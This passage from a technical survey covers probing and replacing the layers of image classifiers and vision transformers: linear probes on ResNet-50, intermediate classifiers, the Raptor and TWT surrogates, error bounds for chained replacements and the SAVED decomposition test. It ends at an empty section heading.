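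4. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from h. It computes Wh + b, which is one score per class, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.
5. Measure its accuracy on new images, and repeat the procedure at other cuts.

Pooling keeps the probe small. Without it, a probe after stage 1 would need 802,816 weights for each of the 1,000 classes, or about 800 million in total, while ResNet-50 itself has about 25 million. Such a large probe could memorize its training images. For Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, Alain and Bengio kept 1,000 randomly chosen activations at most cuts instead of pooling. Training a linear probe is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

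They probed a trained ResNet-50 after each of its 16 blocks:

| Stage | Channels the probe receives | Error after the first block | Error after the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 94% | 88% |
| 2 | 512 | 87% | 76% |
| 3 | 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
| 4 | 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

The error fell at every block except the first in stage 3, where it rose by one point. Alain and Bengio asked whether successive blocks refine one representation or change it more fundamentally. The gradual decline fits refinement. The only sudden improvement came at the start of stage 4, where the error fell from 51% to 41%. That drop is hard to interpret because the number of channels doubles there and the probe receives twice as many inputs.

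A lower probe error deeper in the network means that the classes have become more linearly separable, so weighted sums of the activations distinguish them better. The network hasn't added information about the class. Each interface in the chain depends only on the one before it, so by the data processing inequality it can't contain more information about the label. The pixels already contain everything ResNet-50 needs, although a probe on them is wrong 99% of the time. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same picture printed as raw computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person couldn't use it to recognize the lion quickly.

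Some of the improvement doesn't require training. In a small network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the probe error fell from 8% to 2% across layers with random weights, mostly at the first ReLU. Showing that a layer has learned something useful therefore requires comparing it with an untrained copy.

Low probe accuracy can be informative too. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network with a connection that skipped the first half. The network learned its task, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the skipped half.

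### Right in the middle, wrong at the end

*Shallow-Deep Networks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, 2018) uses intermediate classifiers to follow the predictions for individual images. Each network has six of these classifiers, attached after roughly 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the computation. Each classifier shrinks large channels to a 4×4 grid and applies a single linear layer. The main example is a frozen VGG-16 that reached 59% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, the set of 64×64 photographs in 200 classes on which it was trained.

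The first classifier was right for 24% of the test images. The next five added 15%, 14%, 6%, 8% and 4% that no earlier classifier had got right, and the final layer added another 4%. At least one of the seven was right for 75% of the images, 16 points more than the final layer alone. Kaya and colleagues call this overthinking, because the network could have classified the extra images correctly at an earlier depth. For 46 images, only the first classifier was right. They suspect these images contain distracting details that only the later layers pick up.

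The 75% is an ideal figure, since reaching it would require knowing which of the seven answers to trust. Stopping at the first sufficiently confident answer gave at most 60.4% accuracy, which recovers about two of the 16 points. Any seven classifiers that make partly different mistakes would also have a higher combined total than the best one alone, even if they came from separate networks.

Kaya and colleagues' experiment with a sabotaged network gives clearer evidence. An attacker can train a network to behave normally until a chosen mark appears in the image, which is called a backdoor. Their VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 classified nearly every picture with a small white square in the corner as a dog. On pictures with the square, the fourth intermediate classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the final layer 12%. The correct answer was still available after more than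 half of the computation, but the later layers overrode it.

However, an intermediate classifier can miss information that determines the network's answer. VGG-16 has no shortcut connections, so information about the white square can reach the final layers only through the activations that the fourth classifier also receives. The square has little effect on that classifier's output, but it does affect the output of the later layers.

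### Treating each depth as a model with its own decisions

In *Hybrid CNN-Interpreter*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) connect every layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, directly to a final layer that outputs a probability. They do the same for the stages and blocks of a ResNet. They call the results submodels, which are prefix models in the terms used here.

They trained both networks to detect tumours in brain scans, using 253 scans that they flipped and rotated to obtain 2,065. For one scan that the ResNet classified correctly, the predictions improved up to the end of stage 2 (their stage 3) and then became worse. They conclude that more layers don't always improve performance. Their evidence is four individual scans for AlexNet and one for the ResNet, with no accuracies over a test set, so the experiment illustrates the method but shows little about what stages generally do.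 They also don't explain how they fitted the connections, even though the layers' outputs differ in size.

Tzach, Meir and colleagues (2023) give more complete measurements in *The mechanism underlying successful deep learning*. They first train a network in the usual way, for example VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. They then freeze the layers up to some depth and train a new linear layer on the output of those layers, without averaging over the grid. Finally, they switch off all of the new layer's weights except those from one filter, to see which classes that filter supports.

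| Convolutional layers kept | Inputs to the new layer | Weights in the new layer | Accuracy | Stray responses per filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16,384 | 163,840 | 72.5% | 19.6 |
| 4 | 8,192 | 81,920 | 85.2% | 18.3 |
| 7 | 4,096 | 40,960 | 93.1% | 6.4 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 20,480 | 94.0% | 3.8 |
| 13 | 512 | 5,120 | 94.0% | 1.5 |

The last column comes from a 10×10 grid for each filter, which records how strongly images of each class raise the score of every class. After layer 13, a typical filter favours a group of about three classes. Images from the group raise the scores of every class in the group. Tzach and colleagues count the few strong responses elsewhere in the grid as noise. A single filter cannot classify images on its own, because it picks the same class almost regardless of the image.

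The filters succeed together because their groups overlap differently. Each class belongs to the groups of about 150 of the 512 filters. An image of a cat gets about 150 units of support for "cat" from those filters, while the other classes in their groups share the remaining support, with at most about 33 units each. Tzach and colleagues could remove 150 filters at random without losing accuracy, which shows that the new linear layer has more inputs than it needs. This doesn't test whether the original network's later layers need all the filters, because the new layer has replaced them. A follow-up, *Towards a universal mechanism for successful deep learning* (2023), reports similarly small groups, averaging two classes, at layer 10 of VGG-16 on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

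Accuracy doesn't change between layers 10 and 13, but the activations do. The new linear layer needs only a quarter as many weights after layer 13 as after layer 10, and the filters respond more cleanly. A stage can therefore be useful even if it doesn't raise accuracy.

In *Hierarchical Channel Stacking*, Shoaib, Borigi and colleagues (2026) combine the outputs of a network's first three stages to detect AI-generated images. The network is a ResNet-50 already trained for this task. For each channel, they train a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) to estimate the probability that the image is fake. They keep the 20 best channels from each stage and feed the 60 probabilities to another random forest, which makes the decision.

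Shoaib and colleagues measured performance by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages the result over the two classes. The three stages together reached 86.7%, compared with 84.7% for the best pair (stages 1 and 3) and 80.3% for the best single stage (stage 2). They infer that the stages carry complementary information. The number of inputs might also explain part of the gain, since a single stage supplies only 20 of the 60 channels. They found that performance rises quickly with the number of channels before levelling off at around 60. An ordinary ResNet trained end to end for the task reached 99.4%.

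The network computes the stages in series, but here they supply their scores in parallel. Stage 3 can't contain information that was absent from the full output of stage 1, so combining the two helps only because each makes different information easy to extract. Shoaib and colleagues also calculated how much each stage contributed to the final decision. Stage 1 contributed most for fakes made by diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise, while stage 3 contributed most for those made by generative adversarial networks, which are trained to fool a detector. The two kinds of fakes came from different datasets, which Shoaib and colleagues acknowledge could account for some of the difference.

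### The best depth depends on the question

Many current vision models are transformers, which divide an image into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. Each block first uses attention to exchange information between tokens, then processes each token with a small feedforward network. All blocks have the same width, so a probe receives the same number of inputs after each one.

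The last layer of these models isn't always the best one to probe. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a model trained to match images and videos with text. Its most useful features for tasks such as object detection and depth estimation are in its intermediate layers. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that classifiers trained on intermediate layers often handle unfamiliar kinds of images much better than classifiers trained on the last layer before the output, even when they have seen only familiar images in training.

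Other work had found the last layer best for most vision transformers. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) attribute the disagreement to the choice of test images, because the earlier work used only ImageNet, which was part of the models' training data. They probed a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on 11 datasets. The less the images resembled the training data, the worse the last layers did compared with the middle ones. After they fine-tuned the whole model on each dataset, the last layers were best again.

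*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study, covering 18 datasets and 15 models with up to 7 billion parameters. It also probes eight places inside each block. The block's output, the usual place for a cut, was the best kind of location for only 5.9% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset. For 64.8%, the best results came from the activations inside the feedforward network. These activations generally have more dimensions than the block's output, so the probe has more features to use.

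The gains were small on easy datasets and larger on difficult ones. For one version of the DINOv2 model, choosing the best location added 0.1 points to an accuracy of 99.0% on CIFAR-10, and 8.4 points to an accuracy of 59.6% on a set of simple drawings. These gains are upper limits, because the study selected the best location using the test images. When the study corrupted CIFAR-10 images more severely, the best location was closer to the start of the network.

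Late layers tend to make distinctions that matter for the original training task easier to extract and others harder. This fits the data processing inequality, and it means that the accuracy of a decision read from an interface depends on the question. A probe for bird species and a probe for drawings could be most accurate at different stages of the network.

### Available information and used information

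A model may not use all the information that a probe can read from it, and there are examples in large models that answer questions about images. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) trained probes on Qwen-2.5VL-7B at the output of its image-processing part, the link to its language model, and the language model's last layer. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, the probes identified the birds much better than the model's own answers did, at every level from broad groups to species. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on labelled photographs from the same dataset, so the gap does not measure exactly how much information the model leaves unused. *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026) reports a similar gap for questions about documents.

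Readers can also easily credit a stage with an improvement that depends on other parts of the network. In ResNet-50, the probe error falls by 25 points between the end of stage 2 and the end of stage 3, but both values measure prefix models, which include the earlier stages, so the drop doesn't measure stage 3 alone. It also doesn't show whether stage 4 relies on the improvement.

The added classifier also does some computation itself. Kaya and colleagues added six classifiers to a MobileNet, a compact image classifier, which raised its parameter count from 3.4 to 11.2 million. Together, the added classifiers had more than twice as many parameters as the original network. In Tzach and colleagues' experiments, the linear layer after the first two convolutional layers has over four times as many weights as those two layers combined. Part of the 72.5% accuracy at that depth reflects what the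 linear layer learned.

The logit lens avoids training a new classifier by applying the network's own final layer to earlier activations. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses it to find the layer at which the correct class first ranks highest. This works in a vision transformer because all blocks have the same width. In ResNet-50, the final layer expects 2,048 channels, so it would fit only within stage 4. A poor result is also ambiguous, since an early layer might encode the answer in a format that the final layer can't decode.

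To find out whether later stages use some information, one has to change it and observe the output, because a probe's accuracy is the same whether or not they use it. Suppose a probe uses the direction w in the activations h, so that its score is w · h. Subtracting (w · h)w/|w|² from h sets that score to zero and leaves the part of h perpendicular to w unchanged. With h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the edited activations are (0, 4). If the next stage computes 2h₂, its output stays at 8, so the information was available but unused. If it computes h₁ + 2h₂, it does use the information, and its output drops from 11 to 8.

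Probes and interventions can also lead to different conclusions about which parts of a network matter. In ResNet-50, the probe error doesn't improve at the first block of stage 3, where the resolution drops. Yet when Veit and colleagues deleted single blocks from other residual networks, performance fell most when the deleted block was in this position. Such a block may prepare features that become useful only after further processing, and a probe placed directly after it doesn't measure that later benefit.

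### Building concepts out of concepts

Many descriptions of deep networks claim that early layers represent edges, later ones combine edges into parts, and the last ones combine parts into objects. On this view, each stage is a model that takes simpler concepts and returns more complex ones. This is a stronger claim than saying that later layers make classes easier to separate. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that the layered structure doesn't justify it, because the network composes functions, which is different from composing concepts.

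Duede distinguishes two meanings of "representation". In the functional sense, an activation pattern is a representation if it has an identifiable effect on behaviour. In the relational sense, it has to correspond to something in the world, as a variable for height in a statistical model corresponds to people's height. Duede accepts that networks have functional representations and that their inputs and outputs represent things in the world, but he denies that we have good reason to assign such worldly meanings to the layers in between.

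Duede illustrates the problem with a photograph of a painting of an orchard. Much of the visual information about the orchard may survive in the photograph, but the photograph represents the painting. In the same way, each layer of a network might be said to represent the previous layer without representing any part of the scene. Information can also be lost between layers. Duede points to adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to notice that still cause the network to make confident errors.

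One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts a property of materials from their chemical elements. Its developers found that activations in the first layer grouped elements much as the periodic table does, and that later layers reflected interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede objects that they assumed what they needed to prove, which is that the layers have chemical content at all.

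The strongest reply relies on interventions. If erasing a supposed "wheel" direction after stage 2 weakens a "car" direction after stage 3, and strengthening it has the opposite effect, then stage 3 builds the "car" feature on the "wheel" feature. Such results would show that the network composes its features in an orderly way, which the formula for a chain of functions does not guarantee. Melander and Alaoui's analysis of what hidden neurons contribute to the output is a step toward such tests.

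However, these experiments would establish representation only in the functional sense. The "wheel" direction might actually respond to the road surface under the car, and erasing it would still lower the "car" score. To rule this out, researchers would also have to vary the scene itself, for example with photographs of cars without wheels and of empty roads.

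## Replacing stretches of layers with smaller models

The replacement test swaps several consecutive blocks of a network for a smaller model, whereas probing leaves the network unchanged. Recent work mostly uses vision transformers because their blocks all have the same width, so one block can replace several. To decide which blocks to replace together, researchers usually start by comparing activations at different depths.

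### Similarity between layers

In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) calculate the cosine of the angle between the lists of numbers that represent the same token after two different blocks. Averaging over tokens and images gives one number for each pair of blocks, so a twelve-block transformer yields a 12×12 matrix. In the matrices of many vision transformers, the high values form squares along the diagonal. Each square corresponds to a run of consecutive blocks with similar outputs, and the similarity drops at its borders. Jacobs and colleagues call each run a phase, which is a stage whose borders are found by measurement rather than chosen by the designer.

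The cosine only works for lists of equal length, so in ResNet-50 it could compare blocks within a stage but not across stages. Another measure, linear CKA, avoids this problem by comparing which inputs produce similar activations at each depth. In *Loop to Look Better*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) found squares with this measure in the image encoders of two Qwen models and used those squares to choose which layers to run repeatedly.

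Different computations can produce similar activations. Suppose (10, 0, 0) enters two residual blocks in series, and the first block adds (0, 1, 0) and the second adds (0, 0, 1). The outputs are (10, 1, 0) and (10, 1, 1). Their cosine is 0.995, although the two corrections are orthogonal, because the residual connections carry the 10 through both blocks. The same computation can also produce dissimilar activations. If a block rotates its input by 90 degrees and we apply it twice, the two outputs have a cosine of 0.

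*A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer* (Tomar, Aasan and colleagues, 2026) calls a group of blocks functionally redundant if the outputs fₐ(hₐ₋₁) and f_b(h_b₋₁) are close on average for every pair of blocks a and b in the group, where hₐ₋₁ is the input that block a normally receives. But fₐ(hₐ₋₁) is the activations after block a, so this definition only compares activations, and the two blocks in the example would satisfy it. To test whether two blocks compute the same function, we have to give them the same input.

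### The Block-Recurrent Hypothesis

Jacobs and colleagues propose that each phase really does repeat one computation. Let f_ℓ(x) be the activations of a trained vision transformer after block ℓ for an image x. The network satisfies the Block-Recurrent Hypothesis with tolerance ε if, for any depth ℓ, there are k blocks B₁, …, B_k, with k much smaller than ℓ, and repetition counts n₁, …, n_k that add up to ℓ, such that

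E ‖f_ℓ(x) − (B_k^(n_k) ∘ … ∘ B₁^(n₁))(x)‖ ≤ ε.

B^(n) means applying the same block n times with the same weights. E is the average over natural images, and the bars denote the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The replacement must also use as much computation as the original.

Because the condition covers the intermediate depths, a chain doesn't qualify if one block does all the computation and the others do nothing. The definition sets no upper limit on ε, so any network satisfies it if ε is large enough. Its literal wording also allows a different set of blocks for each depth, and k can't be much smaller than ℓ at the first few depths. The experiments test a clearer version, in which one small set of blocks has to reproduce the activations at every depth.

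To choose the phases, Jacobs and colleagues use what they call a max-cut algorithm. It scores each candidate phase by the average of all similarities between its blocks (counting each block's similarity of 1 with itself) and looks for the division into k consecutive phases with the highest total score. With four blocks, for example, the similarity might be 0.9 between blocks 1 and 2 and between blocks 3 and 4, and 0.5 for all other pairs. Cutting in the middle gives two phases that score 0.95 each, for a total of 1.90. Cutting after the first block gives 1 + 0.76 = 1.76, so the algorithm chooses the middle cut. A phase with a single block always gets the maximum score of 1, so the algorithm also needs a minimum phase length.

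The search uses dynamic programming. To divide the first j blocks into t phases, it takes the best division of the first i blocks into t − 1 phases and adds blocks i + 1 to j as the last phase. It does this for each possible i and keeps the division with the highest total. The problem is small for twelve blocks, which can be cut into three phases in only 55 ways.

### Training a surrogate for every depth

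The surrogate, called Raptor, has one block for each phase and applies it once for every original block in that phase. The main experiments use the base-size version of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. This version has twelve blocks, which the algorithm divides into blocks 1–7, 8–10 and 11–12 when k = 3. Raptor therefore applies its first block seven times, its second three times and its third twice.

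Ordinary distillation trains a small model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a large one (the teacher). Raptor is instead trained to match the teacher's activations after each of the teacher's twelve blocks. The loss is the sum of ‖ãₗ − aₗ‖ over all depths ℓ, where aₗ are the teacher's activations at depth ℓ and ãₗ are Raptor's. During training, as in use, Raptor receives its own previous output at each step.

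Training has two rounds, each with 20 passes through ImageNet. In the first, each block learns its phase separately, starting from the teacher's activations at the beginning of the phase. For the first five passes, the loss also includes a term for teacher forcing, in which the block receives the teacher's activations at every step instead of its own output. In the second round, Jacobs and colleagues connect the blocks and train the whole chain.

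The repetitions aren't identical, because a small network takes the depth as input and produces scaling factors for the block's two corrections and its output. The network has only about 40,000 parameters, compared with 7 million in the block, but it lets the block behave differently at each step. In one series of experiments it raised accuracy by 2.5 points, so the evidence supports a slightly weaker claim than the one in the definition.

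### How well Raptor reproduces DINOv2

Jacobs and colleagues trained linear probes on the final activations of DINOv2 and of each Raptor. On ImageNet, DINOv2 reached 84.5% accuracy, and Raptors with two, three and four blocks reached 81.2%, 83.0% and 83.2%. The paper describes the first two results as recovering 96% and 98% of DINOv2's accuracy. (The abstract of the conference version, *Block Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers*, gives 94% for two blocks.)

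These percentages are shares of the teacher's accuracy, so they don't measure how often Raptor and DINOv2 give the same answer. The two-block Raptor could disagree with DINOv2 on as few as 3.3% of images, if it repeats all of DINOv2's mistakes and adds a few more, or on as many as 34.3%, if the two never make a mistake on the same image. Raptor's error rate is also about a fifth higher than DINOv2's (18.8% versus 15.5%), a loss that looks smaller when expressed as a share of accuracy.

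The losses are larger for tasks that need detail at every position. On ADE20k, where the model labels each pixel and is scored on the overlap between predicted and true regions, DINOv2 scores 47.5 and the three Raptors score 39.6, 43.0 and 43.6. The small version of DINOv2 scores 44.6, better than all three Raptors, with about a quarter of the computation. The pattern is the same for estimating distances in a scene. Raptor's activations mostly have a cosine above 0.7 with DINOv2's at the same depth, but a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so Raptor matches DINOv2's intermediate activations only loosely.

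A Raptor with three distinct blocks has about 21 million block parameters, compared with 85 million for the original twelve blocks. But it still runs twelve blocks one after another, so it takes as long as the original. Jacobs and colleagues say their goal is to show that the network has a short description, not to compress it. They prove that it has one under a measure called Levin complexity, which adds the length of a program to the logarithm of its running time. The proof assumes an exact replacement (ε = 0), which none of the Raptors achieves.

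### Do the phases matter?

A surrogate can fit well even if the borders between its phases are arbitrary, so Jacobs and colleagues also tested the borders. They fine-tuned a twelve-block transformer on CIFAR-100 to 90.7% accuracy and trained Raptors with two, three and four blocks to imitate it. For comparison, they used ten random divisions into consecutive phases and ten random groupings of non-consecutive blocks. The two-block Raptor came close to the original, and the algorithm's phases were often better than the random ones by more than one standard deviation. This is only moderate evidence for the borders, because about one in six draws from a normal distribution is that far above the mean.

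A test of a block's function should include unfamiliar inputs. Jacobs and colleagues provided these by replacing one, two or three blocks of DINOv2 with copies of other blocks, then measuring ImageNet accuracy without retraining. Copies from the same phase preserved accuracy, while copies from another phase made it collapse. This fits the earlier finding that blocks of a ResNet can be swapped within a stage, and it is the most direct evidence that blocks in a phase do interchangeable work. However, blocks in the same phase are also closer together, which could also explain the result. Activations in DINOv2 grow steadily with depth, so a late block copied to an early position might do damage because its corrections are too large there. Comparing replacements between neighbouring blocks across a phase border with replacements between neighbouring blocks inside a phase would separate the two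 explanations.

Phases also depend on how a network was trained. Stochastic depth is a training method that skips blocks at random. Jacobs and colleagues trained transformers on CIFAR-100 with skipping probabilities from 0 to 0.9, but left out the results from 0.7 upwards because training had become erratic. Below 0.7, more skipping made the activations at different depths more alike and made the networks easier for a Raptor to imitate. It also improved accuracy. A plausible reason is that each block has to work with its predecessor's input when the predecessor is skipped, as well as with its output otherwise, which pushes neighbouring blocks towards a common format.

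A Raptor reproduces the activations of a transformer with random weights better than those of a trained one, which is the most awkward result for the hypothesis. An untrained network has no learned stages, so a good fit alone can't show that training organized a network into reusable parts. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the phases come partly from the residual architecture and partly from learning. When they deliberately trained a network for too long, the fit got worse once the network started to memorize its training images, which suggests that learning plays some part.

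### Replacing a phase with a single step

Tomar and colleagues accept that the blocks fall into phases, but reject the claim that blocks within a phase repeat the same function. They argue that blocks which each make a small change in a similar direction would produce the same squares in the similarity matrix, whether or not they compute the same function. If so, one larger step should work as well as several repeated ones.

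Their method, Transformer-Within-Transformer (TWT), replaces each phase with one ordinary transformer block that runs once:

1. Divide the network into as few phases as possible, such that the activations after the first and last blocks of each phase stay within a chosen cosine distance.
2. For each phase, try out every original block and an average of them all as a replacement, and start from the one that comes closest to the activations at the end of the phase.
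3. Train all the replacements together to match the teacher's activations at the end of each phase and its final output.

They tested six-block versions of three twelve-block models on ImageNet, and trained Raptors with six distinct blocks for comparison.

| Model | Original | Raptor, 6 blocks run 12 times | TWT, 6 blocks run once each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 83.1% | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| DINOv2 | 84.6% | 84.0% | 84.2% |
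| DINOv3 | 85.2% | 84.6% | 84.4% |

In classification, TWT was about as accurate as Raptor with half the computation, so the repeated steps don't seem to be needed for that task. With five blocks, TWT lost between 1.0 and 2.2 points relative to the original networks. Repetition helped somewhat more in labelling pixels, where Raptor lost 3.1 points on DINOv2 and 5.8 on DINOv3, while TWT lost 4.4 and 7.5. Tomar and colleagues suggest that tasks which use every patch depend more on the intermediate steps.

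Two simpler replacements did worse. NOSE replaces whole blocks with feed-forward networks, which can't exchange information between patches. It lost 1.6 to 2.0 points even though it kept almost 80% of the computation. TOAST fits a single linear map from the beginning of a phase to its end. A phase is therefore simpler than the blocks it contains, but it still has to combine information from different parts of the image.

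The experiments provide less evidence about where the borders between phases are. Tomar and colleagues also compared TWT with WDPruning, which reduces depth without looking for phases. At six blocks, WDPruning was only 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3 points less accurate than TWT on the three models. Both methods kept most of the accuracy after halving the depth.

In models for microscope images of tissue, the replacement sometimes scored higher than the original. Tomar and colleagues attribute this to noise that the extra blocks accumulate. When they randomly shifted and recoloured the images, the activations of the shortened model varied 38% to 50% less than the original's at the borders between phases. That may be an advantage in practice, but the two models respond differently to the same changes, so a surrogate that improves on the original in this way isn't a faithful account of it.

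### Networks trained to repeat one block

Other researchers build the repetition into the network from the start. In *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) trained bViT, which applies a single block repeatedly, and compared it with ordinary transformers of the same width and depth.

| Width | Steps | Ordinary transformer | bViT | Parameters (millions) |
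|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 12 | 78.2% | 68.1% | 22.0 and 2.5 |
| 768 | 12 | 78.9% | 77.9% | 86.6 and 8.6 |
| 1,024 | 24 | 80.8% | 80.5% | 304.3 and 14.6 |

Both models in each row need the same amount of computation. Separate weights for each depth barely help at the two larger widths, but the narrow model loses ten points without them. *Procedural Core* (2026) found a similar limit in another narrow transformer. Sharing weights across all blocks made that model worse, so the final design shares them only among the middle blocks and keeps the first and last separate.

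bViT is evidence about what an architecture can learn. An ordinary transformer might reach the same accuracy in a completely different way, so bViT's success doesn't show that trained transformers repeat one computation. Raptor is more relevant to that claim because it has to follow the activations of an existing network.

bViT does show that a network can have distinct stages even when every step uses the same weights. When Byra and colleagues read out its prediction after each of the twelve steps, accuracy stayed low for about six steps and then rose sharply. The model's attention picked out the main object best around the middle steps and became less precise later, while classification was still improving. Individual neurons responded to simple textures early on and to more structured patterns later. The same block does different things because it receives different inputs. So even if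 a Raptor fits perfectly, the blocks in a phase may do different jobs that an explanation of the network would need to distinguish.

Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *One Block, Multiple Depths*, let the shared block change with depth. Their model, reViT, uses the same attention weights at every step but has several sets of feed-forward weights, which they call experts. A small network takes the relative depth (0 at the first step, 1 at the last) and produces mixing proportions g₁, …, g_E that sum to 1. The feed-forward weights for that step are g₁θ₁ + … + g_Eθ_E, where θₑ are the weights of expert e. The model mixes the weights before using them, so extra experts take up memory but add almost no computation.

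At width 384, reViT's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 70.6% with one expert to 78.2% with four. This was close to the 79.9% of an ordinary transformer trained the same way. At width 768, reViT reached 83.0% with four experts, compared with 82.8% for the ordinary transformer.

Bulat and colleagues also trained reViT to imitate DINOv2, but only its final output. Nothing required the steps in between to resemble DINOv2's.

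| Surrogate for DINOv2 | Depths it had to match | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k score |
|---|---|---|---|
| reViT, 1 expert | Last | 79.4% | 39.7 |
| reViT, 2 experts | Last | 82.2% | 43.0 |
| Raptor, 2 blocks | All 12 | 81.2% | 39.6 |
| reViT, 4 experts | Last | 83.5% | 44.6 |
| Raptor, 4 blocks | All 12 | 83.2% | 43.6 |
| reViT, 8 experts | Last | 83.9% | 45.8 |
| DINOv2 | – | 84.5% | 47.5 |

With one expert, reViT is a single block repeated twelve times, with no phases, yet it recovers 94% of DINOv2's accuracy. Raptor needs two blocks to recover 96%, so its high accuracy is weak evidence for a border between phases. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the training methods differ. A model can also reach such accuracy without reproducing the teacher's intermediate activations, so the error at each depth is more informative than the final accuracy about whether a surrogate computes what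 the original computes.

### How errors add up along the chain

Suppose we do measure the error of each replacement separately. How small do these errors have to be for the whole chain to stay close to the original? Let a network consist of three stages g₁, g₂ and g₃, with replacements ĝ₁, ĝ₂ and ĝ₃. Two numbers matter for each stage:

- εᵢ is the largest distance between the outputs of ĝᵢ and gᵢ when both receive the same input.
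- Lᵢ is the sensitivity of the original stage (its Lipschitz constant). If two inputs are a distance d apart, the outputs of gᵢ are at most Lᵢ·d apart.

After the first stage, the error is at most ε₁. The second replacement receives this slightly wrong input, which I call u, instead of the correct input h. By the triangle inequality,

‖ĝ₂(u) − g₂(h)‖ ≤ ‖ĝ₂(u) − g₂(u)‖ + ‖g₂(u) − g₂(h)‖ ≤ ε₂ + L₂ε₁.

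The first term is the new error that the second replacement makes, and the second is the old error after g₂ has stretched it. Repeating the step for the third stage gives ε₃ + L₃(ε₂ + L₂ε₁), so the total error is at most

ε₁L₂L₃ + ε₂L₃ + ε₃.

If every ε is 0.1 and L₂ = L₃ = 2, the bound is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7, seven times the error of any single replacement. More than half comes from the first stage, because the two later stages can each double that error. With twelve stages instead of three and the same values, the bound would be about 410. If every stage halved the differences between its inputs, the total could not exceed 0.2 for any number of stages.

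The bound describes the worst case, and real errors may partly cancel or shrink. When Jacobs and colleagues slightly disturbed DINOv2's activations, the direction of the activations on average moved back towards its original path in later blocks. But the token used for classification, which collects information about the whole image, was more sensitive to disturbances near the end of the network.

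The derivation also requires εᵢ to hold for the inputs that the replacement actually receives, including slightly wrong ones, so measuring the error only on the original network's activations is not enough. For example, when Raptor's blocks were trained with teacher forcing alone, each learned to predict the next activations from correct ones, and the resulting three-block chain had an accuracy of 3.9%. Training the blocks on their own outputs raised it to 72.7%. With two further improvements, the separately trained blocks reached 76.7% when joined, and training the whole chain raised this to 82.4%.

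The last step matters for the claim that each stage is a model of its own, because training the chain as a whole lets later blocks learn to correct the errors of earlier ones. The final 83.0% (after adjusting the classifier) therefore comes from replacements that have adapted to one another. The 76.7% is closer to the result of replacing the stages independently. TWT also trains its replacements together.

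### Agreement near the decision boundary

Whether an error of 0.7 matters depends on the image. If the error is in the final class scores, the gap between any two scores can change by at most √2 × 0.7, or about 1. The prediction therefore stays the same for an image whose best class leads by more than 1, but it may change if the lead is smaller. A replacement has to be tested on images with small leads in particular, because they lie close to the decision boundary.

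In a framework called SAVED, Lee and colleagues set numerical thresholds for the conditions of their test for decomposed models, described earlier. They calculate the lead of the best class over the second best for every test input and select the 20% of inputs with the smallest leads. The decomposed model may disagree with the original on at most 10% of these inputs, including an allowance for sampling error. Any two components may share at most half of the units they use between them, and each component must drop at least 30% of the original's units.

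Lee and colleagues build the components by making one copy of the network for each class. They keep the weights fixed and learn which units to switch off in each copy, aiming for half. The decomposed model then chooses the class whose copy gives it the highest score. To make the copies accurate near the boundary between classes, they train the copies partly on inputs that lie almost exactly on it. They find these inputs by repeatedly halving the distance between two inputs with different predictions.

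| Model and task | Classes | Disagreement near the boundary | Largest overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, DBPedia-14 (topics of encyclopedia entries) | 14 | 5.2% | 36% | Passed |
| BERT-small, AG News (topics of news articles) | 4 | 21.3% | 40% | Failed |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 10 | Above the limit | Within the limit | Failed |
| DeiT-small, CIFAR-10 | 10 | Above the limit | Within the limit | Failed |

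The overlap condition was essential. With an existing pruning method that removes individual weights, predictions differed from the original BERT's on only 1% of the inputs near the boundary for DBPedia-14. However, the components overlapped by 99%, so the method had kept almost the same network 14 times. In the vision models, removing individual weights could also restore much of the agreement, but only with nearly identical components.

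Lee and colleagues conclude that language models store information about each class in separate parts, while vision models spread it over features that many classes share. The evidence for this general contrast is weak because it rests on one success. The same language model failed on its other task, and the vision models were tested on a different dataset with a different number of classes. Even in the successful case, the component for one class disagreed with the original on 51% of the inputs near its boundary, and the result held only because the other components compensated.

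These components work in parallel, so the failures of ResNet-34 and DeiT-small aren't evidence against the phases that Jacobs and colleagues found. A chain can use features that several classes share. For example, an early stage that finds edges for all ten classes would be a good first model.

The agreement part of the test would still be useful for replacements in series, since it only compares the predictions of two complete models. Judging by their accuracies, the two-block Raptor must disagree with DINOv2 on at least 3.3% of images. If all of these are among the 20% closest to the boundary, the disagreement there is at least 16.5%, above the 10% limit. The same calculation gives a minimum of 7.5% for the three-block Raptor, so it could pass, but only if it repeats nearly all of DINOv2's mistakes.

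## Training stages separately and exchanging them between networks

Raptor's blocks were trained to copy a finished network, and they gained several points of accuracy once they were trained together. A stricter test of whether stages can work independently is to train each one without a finished network to copy, then join them. Another is to cut two trained networks and connect the front of one to the back of the other.

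### Giving each stage its own objective

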